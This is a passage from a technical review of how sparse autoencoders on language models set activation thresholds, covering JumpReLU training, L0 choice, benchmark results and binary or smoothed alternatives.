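Suppose a concept's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the encoder measures it correctly. With λ = 0.01, the threshold settles at 0.1 and the feature stays off for the weakest 10% of cases. With λ = 0.25, it settles at 0.5 and the feature stays off for the weakest half. The data has no natural break at either value. Researchers usually choose λ to get a convenient L0, but that choice also sets how strong the concept must be for the feature to activate.

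Now suppose the readings form two separate groups, with stray readings between 0 and 0.2 and genuine ones between 1.8 and 2. If the threshold starts near zero, keeping the feature active for stray readings only adds error, so training raises the threshold until the window has passed 0.2. The threshold stops there because the density p(θ) is zero inside the gap, which makes the slope zero for any λ.

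The threshold therefore stops at the edge where it entered the gap, and nothing moves it towards the middle. If it started at 1.9 instead, with λ = 0.04, it would fall and stop just below 1.8. The feature would be active on the same training tokens in both cases. But if a new kind of text produced a reading of 0.9, the feature would be active with a threshold of 0.2 and inactive with one of 1.8. If someone used the feature as an alarm on unfamiliar text, whether it went off could therefore depend on where the threshold happened to start in training.

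The slope can also be zero when the threshold is in a bad place. If λ were 10, the penalty for keeping the feature on at a strength of 1.9 would exceed the 3.61 reduction in reconstruction error, so the loss would be lower with the feature permanently off. A threshold that had risen to 0.2 would still stop there, because no readings are close enough to produce a nonzero slope. In a real SAE, the encoder is changing at the same time and may move readings into the gap, so the threshold is unlikely to get stuck this completely.

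A learned threshold is not evidence of a gap, because training produces a threshold whether the values form a continuum, two overlapping groups or two separate groups.

### Starting values, bandwidth and scarce examples

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and set both the bandwidth and every initial threshold to 0.001. At the start of training, almost any positive reading therefore makes a feature active, but only readings between 0.0005 and 0.0015 influence the threshold. They found that these settings worked well across models and layers.

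A narrow window catches few tokens, which makes the slope estimate noisy, while a wide one biases the estimate by including readings away from the threshold. For evenly spread, correct readings and λ = 0.04, a bandwidth of 0.2 would move the resting point from 0.20 to about 0.23, because readings in the lower half of the window are weaker than θ and reduce reconstruction error less than a reading at θ would. If readings thin out quickly as strength increases, the window contains more tokens below the threshold than above it, which pushes the resting point down instead. The shape of the window seems to matter much less, since triangular and bell-shaped windows gave similar trade-offs between L0 and reconstruction.

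All features share one bandwidth, although their readings have different spreads. Rajamanoharan, the paper's lead author, suspected in an online discussion that this bandwidth was too narrow for some features and too wide for others. Giving each feature its own bandwidth would require a reliable way to adapt it during training.

Scarce readings make thresholds slow to adjust as well as noisy. If a feature has positive readings on one token in 10,000, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, then a batch of 4,096 tokens (the paper's batch size) has about a 0.4% chance of containing a reading within a given window 0.001 wide. The other batches provide no information for adjusting the threshold.

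A rough calculation suggests how long such a threshold takes to move. The method trains the logarithm of θ using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00007. Adam rescales slopes so that a steady one moves the parameter by about the learning rate at each step. Going from 0.001 to 0.03 would then take about 49,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, if every batch pushed the threshold in the same direction. For the feature above, it would take around 3 billion tokens. For a feature with readings on one token in 100,000, it would take about 16 billion, twice the length of the paper's training runs. These are only rough estimates, since stray readings would speed up the early part of the climb. The SAEs' overall training curves had levelled off by 8 billion tokens, but a flat average curve could hide many rare features whose thresholds were still moving.

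The way researchers control L0 also affects the thresholds. Instead of a fixed penalty per active feature, the JumpReLU paper tried a penalty of λ(L0/target − 1)² on each token. With λ = 1 and a target of 80, activating one more feature on a token with 88 active features increases the penalty by about 0.0027. On a token with 60 active features, activating one more reduces the penalty. A feature's threshold therefore depends on how many others tend to be active alongside it, and a feature that mostly appears on tokens with many active features will end up with a higher threshold than an equally reliable one that appears on tokens with few.

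### Anthropic's recipe

In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting, and had not tested every choice separately. Four of the changes bear on the thresholds.

The sparsity penalty now depends on how strongly a feature activates. For a feature of strength f whose decoder direction has length 1, the penalty is λ × tanh(4f), which is 0.38λ at a strength of 0.1, 0.96λ at 0.5 and almost exactly λ at 1. It is nearly flat for strong activations but has a slope for weak ones. Gradients also flow to all the SAE's parameters, not only the thresholds, so training can remove a weak activation by changing the encoder as well as by raising θ. The formula θ = √λ no longer applies.

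The bandwidth is also much larger. Conerly and colleagues scale activation vectors to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, so their numbers can't be compared directly with DeepMind's. The table below converts them for a model with 4,096 dimensions and adds the settings from *SynthSAEBench*, which kept the DeepMind method but retuned it for artificial data.

| Recipe | Typical vector length | Starting θ | Bandwidth ε | θ and ε relative to length |
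|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| Conerly and colleagues | 64 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.7% and 3.1% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 28 | 1 | 1 | 3.6% and 3.6% |

In relative terms, Anthropic's window is about 30 times wider, so many more tokens contribute to each update, but the estimate of the slope is probably more biased.

The third change is a very small penalty on inactive features, which lowers their thresholds to keep them from going permanently silent. Conerly and colleagues found it extremely helpful. For a feature with no readings inside the window, this penalty may be the only thing still moving the threshold.

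Training starts with far too many active features and removes them gradually. The initial biases make about 10,000 features active on each token, and λ rises linearly from zero over the whole run. The best values for the thresholds therefore keep changing until the last step.

The encoder's bias complicates comparisons of thresholds between SAEs, because a low threshold θ does not by itself mean that a feature is easy to activate. A feature is active when w·x + b > θ, or equivalently when w·x > θ − b. With the same w, a feature with θ = 1 and b = 0 is active on the same inputs as one with θ = 0.2 and b = −0.8, but the smallest nonzero output is 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. *Sparse but Wrong* found much lower thresholds in SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe than in BatchTopK SAEs, and their biases also varied less.

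### What happens when L0 is wrong

So far the feature's direction has been fixed and only its threshold has moved. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that the two are linked, because training an SAE with too few active features also changes the directions.

Its smallest experiment uses five concepts in 20 dimensions, with all five directions at right angles. Each concept is present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. When the researchers set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct answer, training moved it away, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first concept's direction. When the researchers instead made the first concept less likely to occur with the others, the four features picked up a negative amount of its direction.

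Mixing occurs because it improves reconstruction when the SAE has too few active features to represent every concept present. If the SAE has to leave out a concept that is probably present, it can add a little of that concept to a feature that is already active. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct directions and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The paper also proves that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training will not settle on it, wherever it starts.

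An L0 that was too high also produced mixed features, but many of the other features remained correct. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the correct features, whereas those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end. This favours recipes that start with low thresholds and many active features, as DeepMind's and Anthropic's do.

A high λ silences weak activations and can also change what a feature detects. A feature for one concept may activate because a related concept is present, or fail to activate because a negatively correlated one is. Adjusting θ after training would not undo this.

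The best evidence that learned thresholds can settle at a natural value comes from the same 50-concept data. *Sparse but Wrong* trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's recipe at many values of λ. L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ, instead of falling steadily as λ rose.

This is what we would expect from the resting-point argument for data with a gap, although Anthropic's penalty makes the match inexact. Each toy concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions are at right angles, so a correct feature reads zero whenever its concept is absent. As long as the concept is rarely very weak when present, the threshold has few readings to cross, and changing λ has little effect. The plateau shows that JumpReLU can find a gap built into the data, but it is not evidence that language models have such a gap.

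### A larger artificial test

*SynthSAEBench* is a harder test, designed to look more like a language model. It has 16,384 concepts. The most common are present in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%, with an average of 34 present at once. Many concepts form hierarchies, in which a specific concept can occur only when its more general parent does, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. When a concept is present, its average strength is between 4 and 5.

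With 768 dimensions, interference is no longer zero. The √(k/d) estimate for random directions puts stray readings at about √(34/768), or 0.21, of a typical strength, which is roughly 1 when the typical strength is 4.5. The readings for absent and present concepts therefore form two groups whose tails overlap.

The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds for each setting. They scored every feature as a detector of its closest matching concept, counting any output above zero as a detection. The F1 score combines a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, with its sensitivity, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

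The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88 out of a possible 1. As L0 rose, sensitivity increased and precision fell, as expected if lower cut-offs let in both more weak genuine readings and more interference. So even when every concept was a linear direction and either fully present or absent, the trained SAEs did not have directions and cut-offs that cleanly separated presence from absence.

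Linear probes, trained on labelled examples from the same data, averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a sensitivity of 0.968, so the information was available in the activation vectors. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the probes had other advantages. They learned their directions from labels, and the researchers tried 499 cut-offs for each probe and kept the one with the best F1 on held-out samples. An SAE's thresholds come from reconstruction error and λ, which have no direct connection to F1. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many features as there were concepts, which encourages features to mix concepts. Running the same cut-off search on each SAE feature's pre-activations would show how much of the gap is due to badly placed thresholds and how much to wrong directions.

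In one variation, which came closer to a continuum, the researchers increased the standard deviation of each concept's strength from 0.5 to 10, so that many occurrences became weak. F1 fell for every SAE, which they attribute to weak occurrences being hard to tell apart from interference. But part of the fall may have been unavoidable, because the paper's formulas set negative strengths to zero. At the widest spread, about a third of the occurrences that count as present would have zero strength.

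### Do the toy results carry over?

*Sparse but Wrong* trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 features on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. The true L0 is unknown for these models, so the paper instead measured the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions. Directions overlap more when their features mix the same concepts, and in toy data the overlap was smallest at the true L0.

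In both language models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using only a few SAE features per task performed best at around the same L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the diagnosis is right, their cut-offs are too strict and their features are mixtures to some degree.

The evidence for an upper limit is weaker. For the Gemma layer, the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range above 200. The paper recommends the measure more for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. Classification accuracy is also an indirect guide, since it depends on the tasks and on how many features the classifier may use.

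The plateau in L0 has less support in real models. In a separate comparison on another layer of Gemma, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK ones on the classification tasks when L0 was high. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that their thresholds may have stayed near the right point for each feature, as in the toy data. That is plausible, but per-feature thresholds could help even without a gap, because features differ in how noisy they are. The same SAEs covered a very wide range of L0 values, so λ can push the total number of active features far from any natural value. *SynthSAEBench* does not test the plateau, because it adjusts λ during training to hit a preset L0.

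*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the advantage of probes over SAEs and the trade-off between precision and sensitivity, so it is useful for testing training methods. It is less useful for testing whether real concepts are all-or-nothing, because moving the cut-off would produce the same trade-off for concepts with continuous strengths. *SynthSAEBench* also warns of "unknown unknowns" and notes that nobody knows how to set the number of concepts or the amount of correlation to match a real model.

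The idea of a correct L0 also assumes that features are all-or-nothing, which is the point in dispute. In the toy data, 11 concepts are present on average because the program that generated the data switched them on. If the strength of a concept in a language model varies continuously down to zero, the number present on a token depends on how weak an occurrence still counts. A threshold could then be badly placed for a particular use, but no single value would be correct for every use.

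## Is there a natural gap in the activations at the threshold?

If almost no pre-activations fell near the threshold θ, its exact position would hardly matter, and the feature's on-or-off output would reflect a gap already present in the pre-activations. Checking this takes little more than a histogram of one feature's pre-activations over many tokens, but nobody appears to have published a systematic survey of such histograms for a JumpReLU SAE. The available evidence consists of a measurement of a related quantity in a small model, some remarks about individual features, and scattered findings on what weak activations mean.

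### What a gap would look like

A gap would appear in a histogram as a nearly empty stretch around θ. A simple way to measure it is by raising θ slightly and finding the share of active tokens the feature loses. The table gives this share for four sets of readings. The middle two use the toy example from the Gated SAE paper, where readings centre on 2 when the concept is present, and on 0 with twice the spread when it is absent.

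| Pre-activations | Active tokens lost when θ rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Two tight groups, near 0.1 and 1.9 | 0% |
| Toy example, concept present on half of tokens | 3% |
| Toy example, concept present on 1% of tokens | 14% |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 2 | 10% |

In the third row, the concept is still either present or absent, but the feature loses more tokens than it would on a true continuum. Stray readings above the threshold outnumber genuine ones by 16 to 1, so the histogram has a single peak near 0 and slopes down smoothly past θ. The lack of a visible gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a rare concept is all-or-nothing.

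Two groups are much easier to detect with labels, because a researcher who knows which tokens contain the concept can plot a separate histogram for each kind of token and see how far they overlap. Statistical tests can look for two groups without labels, but each has a weakness. Hartigan's dip test measures how far the data depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, so it would miss the second group in the third row. Fitting two bell curves could find that group, but two curves also fit better than one when the data form a single lopsided group. Even a clean gap can be hard to see for a rare concept. Arabic script made up 0.13% of tokens in the data Bricken and colleagues used, so if the two groups were equally wide, the second peak would be less than 1/700 as high as the first and would show up only on a logarithmic scale.

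A histogram of outputs can't show whether the pre-activations have a natural gap, because JumpReLU leaves the range between zero and θ empty even when the pre-activations are evenly spread. TopK can also mislead, though less obviously, because its cut-off varies between tokens. Suppose the number of pre-activations halves with each unit of strength, and TopK keeps 10% of those at 0.5, half of those at 1 and all of those at 2 or above. The histogram of outputs then has a hump between 1 and 2, even though the number of pre-activations falls steadily as strength increases.

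If a feature's encoder direction mixes several concepts, as happens when L0 is too low, it can also obscure a gap that a better direction would reveal.

### What published plots show

*Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes histograms of how often each feature is active. These show a cluster of features that are active unusually often, but they don't show whether a single feature's readings form two groups. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues plot the same kind of histogram, and their picture of separate "on" and "off" readings is a toy illustration. The main evaluations of the 2026 Qwen3 SAEs by He and colleagues cover reconstruction and steering.

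A first survey would take little compute. JumpReLU training already counts the readings in a narrow window around each threshold to estimate the slope, so developers could save those counts for every feature at the end of training. For SAEs that are already public, someone would have to run the language model again. Collecting 1,000 active readings for a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would take about 10 million tokens.

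*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al.) comes closest to a general observation. One sentence in an appendix reports that a feature's activations often have several peaks, especially in early layers, but the paper calls this anecdotal and gives no counts. TopK's ranking could turn a smooth decline into a single peak, but several peaks would be harder to explain that way.

They also describe one feature with an unusually clear separation. It recurs in their SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and detects the first token of a text. Its most common activation is between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occur on a first token. Most of its activations are much smaller, occur on later tokens and have no apparent meaning. The researchers suspect that interference causes these smaller activations.

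The feature is active on about 30% of tokens, but the texts were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens are first tokens. About 95% of the feature's activations must therefore be false positives. A token is either first or not, and the feature's values on first tokens are far above its values on other tokens, but TopK's cut-off is well below this gap. A JumpReLU threshold that enters a gap stops there because it receives no gradient, whereas a TopK cut-off depends on the competition between features, so nothing keeps it in any one feature's gap.

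First tokens are an extreme case, since in most layers of GPT-2 small their activation vectors are more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. By contrast, the two features that are active most often in the same SAEs vary with position in the text. One becomes stronger later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens, and the other becomes stronger towards the beginning and is active on about 35%. There is no natural point in a text where "late" begins. Gao and colleagues thought that both features would be active on more tokens if TopK did not remove their lower values. For these two features, the cut-off seems to divide a continuum.

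### The margin between rival features

Baker and Li made the only systematic measurement near a cut-off, while studying variational SAEs. These SAEs add random noise to every pre-activation before choosing which features to keep. The noise is intended to make the SAE learn more general features, but public versions of the design fix the noise setting so that no noise is added. Baker and Li showed that a variational SAE without noise is a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared pre-activations. After they matched five implementation details, they could no longer measure any difference between the two. Their results on cut-offs come from SAEs with the noise switched on.

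They first measured how much noise it takes to change a TopK selection. In one TopK SAE trained without noise, the difference between the smallest pre-activation kept and the largest one dropped had a median of 0.0001 and a 99th percentile of 0.0006. The smallest noise their design allows has a standard deviation of 0.05, at least 80 times that difference on 99% of tokens.

Next they trained SAEs with noise and ran each one twice on the same tokens, with fresh noise each time. They scored the overlap as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Two random selections of 256 features from 2,048 would score 0.067. The noise levels in the table are starting values, which the SAE could adjust during training.

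| Starting noise | TopK overlap | BatchTopK overlap | JumpReLU overlap | JumpReLU active features (target 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.263 | 122 |
| 0.368 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.320 | 203 |
| 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.082 | 0.262 | 0.188 | 0.722 | 269 |
| 0.050 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.709 | 270 |

An overlap of 0.109 means that the two runs share about 50 of their 256 features, when chance would give 32. Even at the lowest noise, the TopK runs share only about 116. Baker and Li examined one TopK model with a starting noise of 0.223. Only 29% of the features it selected would have made the top 256 without noise. Another 47% ranked lower, and the remaining 24% had no positive reading, so noise alone had selected them.

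The noise also made reconstruction worse. A TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance in the activation vectors without noise, 75% at the lowest noise level and 25% at the highest. For TopK and BatchTopK, explained variance and overlap both rose as the noise fell, and the correlation between them was about 0.95.

With JumpReLU, by contrast, the overlap stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 across the seven noise settings Baker and Li compared, while explained variance rose from 68% to 79%. The number of active features stayed near the target at all seven settings. An overlap of 0.71 means the two runs share roughly 224 of about 270 features.

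JumpReLU's stability does not show that its readings stay away from their thresholds. Over those seven settings, the starting noise fell from 0.174 to 0.050. If the readings had formed a fixed continuum around the thresholds and the noise had stayed at its starting value, this drop should have removed about 70% of the switching. The switching barely changed, so either the readings or the noise probably adapted during training. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about a JumpReLU SAE trained without noise.

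The tiny TopK margin is also weak evidence against gaps, because it compares different features on one token, whereas a gap concerns one feature over many tokens. Suppose 100 of 2,048 concepts are present on each token, with readings between 1.8 and 2, and the other 1,948 have stray readings spread between 0 and 0.2. Every feature then has a wide gap, between 0.2 and 1.8. But with k = 256 the cut-off falls among the stray readings, where neighbours are about 0.0001 apart on average. The match with Baker and Li's median is a coincidence of units, but the example shows that a small margin can result simply from ranking many features and keeping a fixed number of them.

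Baker and Li's setting was also unusual. They used a one-layer language model, with a single dictionary size and a single value of k. On each token, 256 features were active, or one in eight, compared with about one in 800 in the sparsest SAEs of He and colleagues. In the study's standard TopK SAEs, three quarters of the features were active on less than 1.25% of tokens, so the remaining quarter must have been active on nearly half of all tokens on average. Many of the features near the cut-off were therefore probably very different from detectors for rare concepts.

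In that SAE, a change of 0.001 in one pre-activation was usually enough to swap the last feature in the top k for the first one left out.

### Noise, weak instances or low confidence?

When the readings form a continuum around θ, how much useful information the threshold discards depends on what the weak readings represent. They might be interference, in which case removing them makes the feature more accurate. They might be weak instances of the concept, such as mildly angry text for a feature that detects anger. The concept might also be strictly present or absent, with weak readings reflecting the model's uncertainty about which.

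In an appendix to the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give some support to the first and third of these. They describe activations near zero as "very noisy", even for features whose strong activations have a clear meaning. They speculate that ReLU SAEs cause this noise because the L1 penalty on a small false activation is small. If so, a feature with a separate threshold should have fewer of these errors. But they also suspect that most concepts are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the strength of a feature tracks the model's confidence. On that view, the exact strengths carry information, and a threshold discards the least certain cases along with the noise.

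The Arabic-script feature's stronger activations are more often correct, but this would normally happen whether the activations are a mixture of genuine and stray readings or a reading that tracks confidence. Its weak activations on text in other scripts are more informative. If they are noise, that text should resemble the text that weakly activates a random direction. If they are weak instances of the feature, the text should have something to do with Arabic, such as Arabic words in Latin letters. A label based on the character set counts both cases as errors.

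Some features seem to be very noisy. Besides the first-token feature, Gao and colleagues found a repetition feature that is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations are on highly repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, but randomly chosen activations usually seem unrelated to repetition. The first-token and repetition features each have a partner that writes in nearly the opposite direction. The researchers suspect that the partner cancels false activations. If so, the SAE uses part of its dictionary to correct for false activations that exceed its cut-off.

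These are again among the most frequently active features, so they may be noisier than most. Most features in the GPT-2 SAEs seemed interpretable even at randomly chosen activations, but for GPT-4 a large fraction of random activations had no single clear meaning. All of these activations had survived TopK, so they show how noisy the weakest remaining ones are but not what the cut-off removed.

Standard interpretability scores are little help in studying activations near the threshold because they mostly test strong ones. For *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, researchers had GPT-4o describe and score 768 features using the 20 contexts that activated each one most. About 10% were uninterpretable, but the researchers warn that this may not reflect how features behave on weakly activating text. In the JumpReLU paper's rating study, people saw examples from the full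 range of strengths but gave only one verdict per feature, so the ratings don't show how interpretable the weak activations were on their own.

Other comparisons do not directly test weak activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that the activations of SAE features were more specific to one concept than those of neurons, but it did not isolate the weak activations. In *From What to How* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, features with stronger top activations were easier to interpret. That comparison is between features, and a feature with clear top activations may still have meaningless weak ones. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer because it keeps only contexts above a chosen activation level. Raising that level left fewer interpretable features, but they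 were of better quality.

Some users avoid the question by ignoring activation strength. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) presents a statistical framework for finding patterns in text and other data that, by default, records only whether a feature is active, on the grounds that researchers do not understand activation strength well. This gives the weakest activation the same weight as the strongest. Someone who estimated the frequency of first tokens by counting how often the first-token feature is active would get 30% instead of 1.6%. Counting only activations above 10 would probably give nearly the right answer.

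The evidence fits a mixture that differs between features: mostly noise for the first-token feature, real but graded information for the position features, and some of each for Arabic script. But nearly all of this evidence comes from activations that had already passed a cut-off. The exception is the Arabic feature, which belongs to a ReLU SAE, and a ReLU SAE may learn different directions from a JumpReLU SAE.

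A direct test would be to take concepts with reliable labels, find the matching JumpReLU features, and sort tokens by pre-activation into narrow bands on both sides of θ. If the share of tokens in each band that contain the concept stays near the concept's overall frequency until just below θ, the threshold is removing noise. If the share starts to rise well below θ, the threshold is also removing evidence that the concept is present.

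## What happens when features are made strictly binary, or the jump is smoothed?

Researchers have built SAEs in which every active feature outputs exactly 1, whatever its strength, and others in which the output rises continuously from zero instead of jumping. If strength above the threshold carried no information, discarding it should barely affect the SAE's performance. If the jump were essential, smoothing it should make performance worse. Both experiments change only the SAE, whereas *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) binarises the language model's own units.

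### Removing the strength

Quirke and colleagues wanted to remove weak activations that nobody can interpret. In one example, a feature's stronger activations fall inside documentation strings in Python code, while its weakest appear in all sorts of text. They also worried that an SAE could encode information in the exact strengths of its features, which a verbal description would miss.

Their binary SAE applies the TopK rule and then replaces every positive value with 1, so the reconstruction is the sum of at most k decoder directions, plus the offset. They trained through the step from 0 to 1 with a straight-through estimator, which uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the step's own slope.

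Most of their results come from transcoders rather than SAEs. A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it predicts the output of one component of the language model from that component's input. They mainly used a version with a skip connection, a linear map that runs directly from input to output. This connection can carry graded information that bypasses the binary features, so it may make losing the features' activation strengths seem less harmful than it is.

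The mean m and standard deviation s of a feature's strength when active give a rough estimate of the error from making it binary. Fixing its active output at m leaves an average squared error of s², whereas dropping the feature leaves m² + s². If the strengths are evenly spread between 1 and 3, knowing only whether the feature is active recovers 92% of its contribution. If they follow an exponential distribution starting at zero, it recovers half. The error therefore depends on how widely strengths vary, and a small error would not prove that strength is meaningless.

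On SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model, the binary versions had higher reconstruction error and damaged the model's predictions more when their output replaced the original. This suggests that a feature's strength carries information that later layers use, but binary SAEs are also harder to train. With the common Adam optimiser, they used only a small fraction of their dictionaries, and the researchers had to switch to another optimiser.

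In the interpretability test, Llama 3.1 described each feature from 40 passages that covered its full range of activation strengths. The model then used the description to judge whether each of 100 passages activated the feature; 50 did, and 50 random ones didn't. The binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones at all layers and values of k when every feature counted equally, but the continuous ones were often slightly better when features were weighted by how often they were active.

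The difference comes from dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. At layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens and had no visible theme. No continuous feature was active on more than 10%.

These scores are a poor measure of sensitivity. One binary feature with perfect scores was described as "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it stayed off for several occurrences of the word in the same passages that activated it. The random passages used as negative examples rarely contain "search", so such misses hardly affect the score.

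Quirke and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend binary coders for most purposes, but the drawback behind that advice did not appear in their one run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. In the test where the judge sees a highlighted token, the binary transcoder scored higher than the non-binary one, with an F1 of 0.880 against 0.779 with equal weights and 0.801 against 0.658 with frequency weights. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run.

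They also trained classifiers limited to a few features each, on the smaller model with k = 32. The table gives the scores in percent. Fine-tuning here is a short extra round of training that brings the language model's predictions with the transcoder in place closer to its original predictions. The Gumbel version splits the dictionary into k groups, activates the top feature in each, and estimates slopes differently.

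| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Gumbel binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In these numbers, the binary transcoders lead at three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning, although the paper's text describes them as behind before fine-tuning and ahead after it. The exception is layer 0, where the plain binary version trails by about five points.

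Ordinary SAE features also remain useful for classification when researchers discard the activation strengths after training. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a method that adds up each feature's activations over a text and reduces the total to on or off. Classifiers trained on these bits beat a word-count baseline and classifiers trained on the model's own activations.

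Knowing whether a feature is on can be enough to assign a label, but reconstruction gets worse without the feature's strength. These results are consistent, because a label such as a text's topic is itself yes-or-no. Neither result shows how much the strength of a particular JumpReLU feature matters, since binary training also changes which directions the features learn. A cleaner test would take a trained SAE, set each feature to its average active strength whenever it is active, and measure how much worse the SAE performs.

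### Does binary training create the dense features?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations moved into the dense features. They infer that polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit to respond to unrelated things, may be impossible to eliminate: "try to remove it, and it gets pushed somewhere else". They add that they cannot prove this.

The dense features may instead be a product of binary coding. Suppose a quantity varies evenly between 0 and 8 across all tokens. A continuous feature can represent it with one direction and one number, but a binary unit can only indicate whether its reading exceeds a fixed level. A binary coder might therefore use three units with cut-offs at 2, 4 and 6, which would be active on 75%, 50% and 25% of tokens. Someone reading passages that activate the middle unit might see no theme, because half of all tokens activate it. The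 quantity still has a single meaning, and the density comes from dividing it into steps. Position in the text is a real example of such a quantity, and some GPT-2 features track it.

Unused features could add to the problem. With k fixed, if 90% of a dictionary never activates, the rest must be active ten times as often on average as they would be if every feature were used. Quirke and colleagues list high numbers of unused features in some of their coders as a limitation.

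JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have dense features, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies, so binary training can't be their only cause. But the comparison at layer 9 suggests that binarising adds many more of them.

Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of a binary transcoder by interpretability score, divided them into groups with roughly equal numbers of activations, and removed one group at a time. Removing nearly any group did about the same damage to the language model's predictions, except for two highly interpretable groups. The predictions therefore depend on the hard-to-interpret features too, but this would be true whether those features mixed unrelated concepts or encoded the strength of one. Checking whether each dense binary feature tracks the strength of some continuous feature would help distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does that,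 the evidence doesn't establish that the hard-to-interpret features are polysemantic.

### Binary units with a penalty on frequency

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained binary units on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with a different training objective and report that they avoided dense features. This suggests that binary outputs do not inevitably lead to dense features.

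Their method has no TopK rule. A unit outputs 1 when its pre-activation is zero or higher, and 0 otherwise. Part of their aim was to measure how many bits of information a set of activation vectors contains, which is much easier with binary codes than with real numbers. To get compact codes, they penalised correlations between units and added a penalty of

−p log₂ p

for each unit, where p is the share of the batch on which the unit is on. TopK limits how many features are active on one token, whereas this penalty also limits how often the same unit is on across many inputs.

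This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the view that binary coding must produce dense features. The penalty is highest, at 0.53, for a unit that is on for 37% of inputs. It is only 0.014 for a unit that is on for 99%, which is less than for one that is on for 1%. Training therefore permits units that are almost always on. For the interpretability tests, Cho and colleagues scored each output by how far it departs from the unit's average, so a unit that is almost always on scores highest when it switches off.

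On all five layers that Cho and colleagues tested, the binary autoencoder's reconstruction error was higher than a TopK SAE's, ranging from about 25% higher to twice as high. The binary autoencoder produced a larger number of interpretable units than any other design on four of the five layers, but their average score was below TopK's on every layer. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and note that the average becomes the highest of any design once they drop some low-scoring features. But dropping low-scoring features would raise any design's average. The uninterpretable information may simply have spread over many rarer units.

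They also tested a version that restores a few levels of strength. It combines each group of C bits into one number before decoding, so two bits give the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The number of decoder directions stays the same.

| Bits per direction | Possible levels | Reconstruction error (× 1,000) | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11.0 | 5,464 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.7 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.0 | 3,023 |
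| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 2,841 |

The second bit cuts the error by 30%, and the third and fourth together bring the total cut to 40%. This suggests that strength matters for reconstruction but that a coarse value gives most of the benefit. However, each extra bit also adds another encoder direction, which could itself improve reconstruction. The number of active features also falls, which fits the idea that one-bit units split graded quantities, such as colour, into several pieces.

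### Replacing the jump with a steep curve

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) lets features keep their varying strengths but changes the jump at the activation threshold. The method starts from a trained SAE, the teacher, and replaces its activation function with a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another. All features share one curve, with 18 trainable coefficients and two scale factors.

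JumpReLU features have different thresholds, so a shared curve only works after rescaling. For a feature with pre-activation z and threshold θ, the new reading is

v = (z − θ)/θ

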